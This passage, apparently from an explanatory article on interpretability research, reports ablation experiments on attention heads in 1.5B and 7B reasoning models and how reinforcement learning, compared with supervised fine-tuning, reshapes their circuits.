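It is also unclear how much the new heads contribute. Switching off some of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. After supervised fine-tuning, switching off about ten of the new heads often brought scores close to zero. This does not settle the question, because removing a few important heads can break a small model whatever those heads do. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the first test, switching off a few heads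 from a trivia circuit also brought every mathematics score to zero.

Reinforcement learning changed the circuits less. Heads joined and left the circuits as the reward rose and fell during training, and only a few of the added heads remained at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes better use of what the model already has. This fits the OLMo 2 result, in which instruction vectors hardly changed during the final stage of reinforcement learning, although that stage involved much less training in reasoning.
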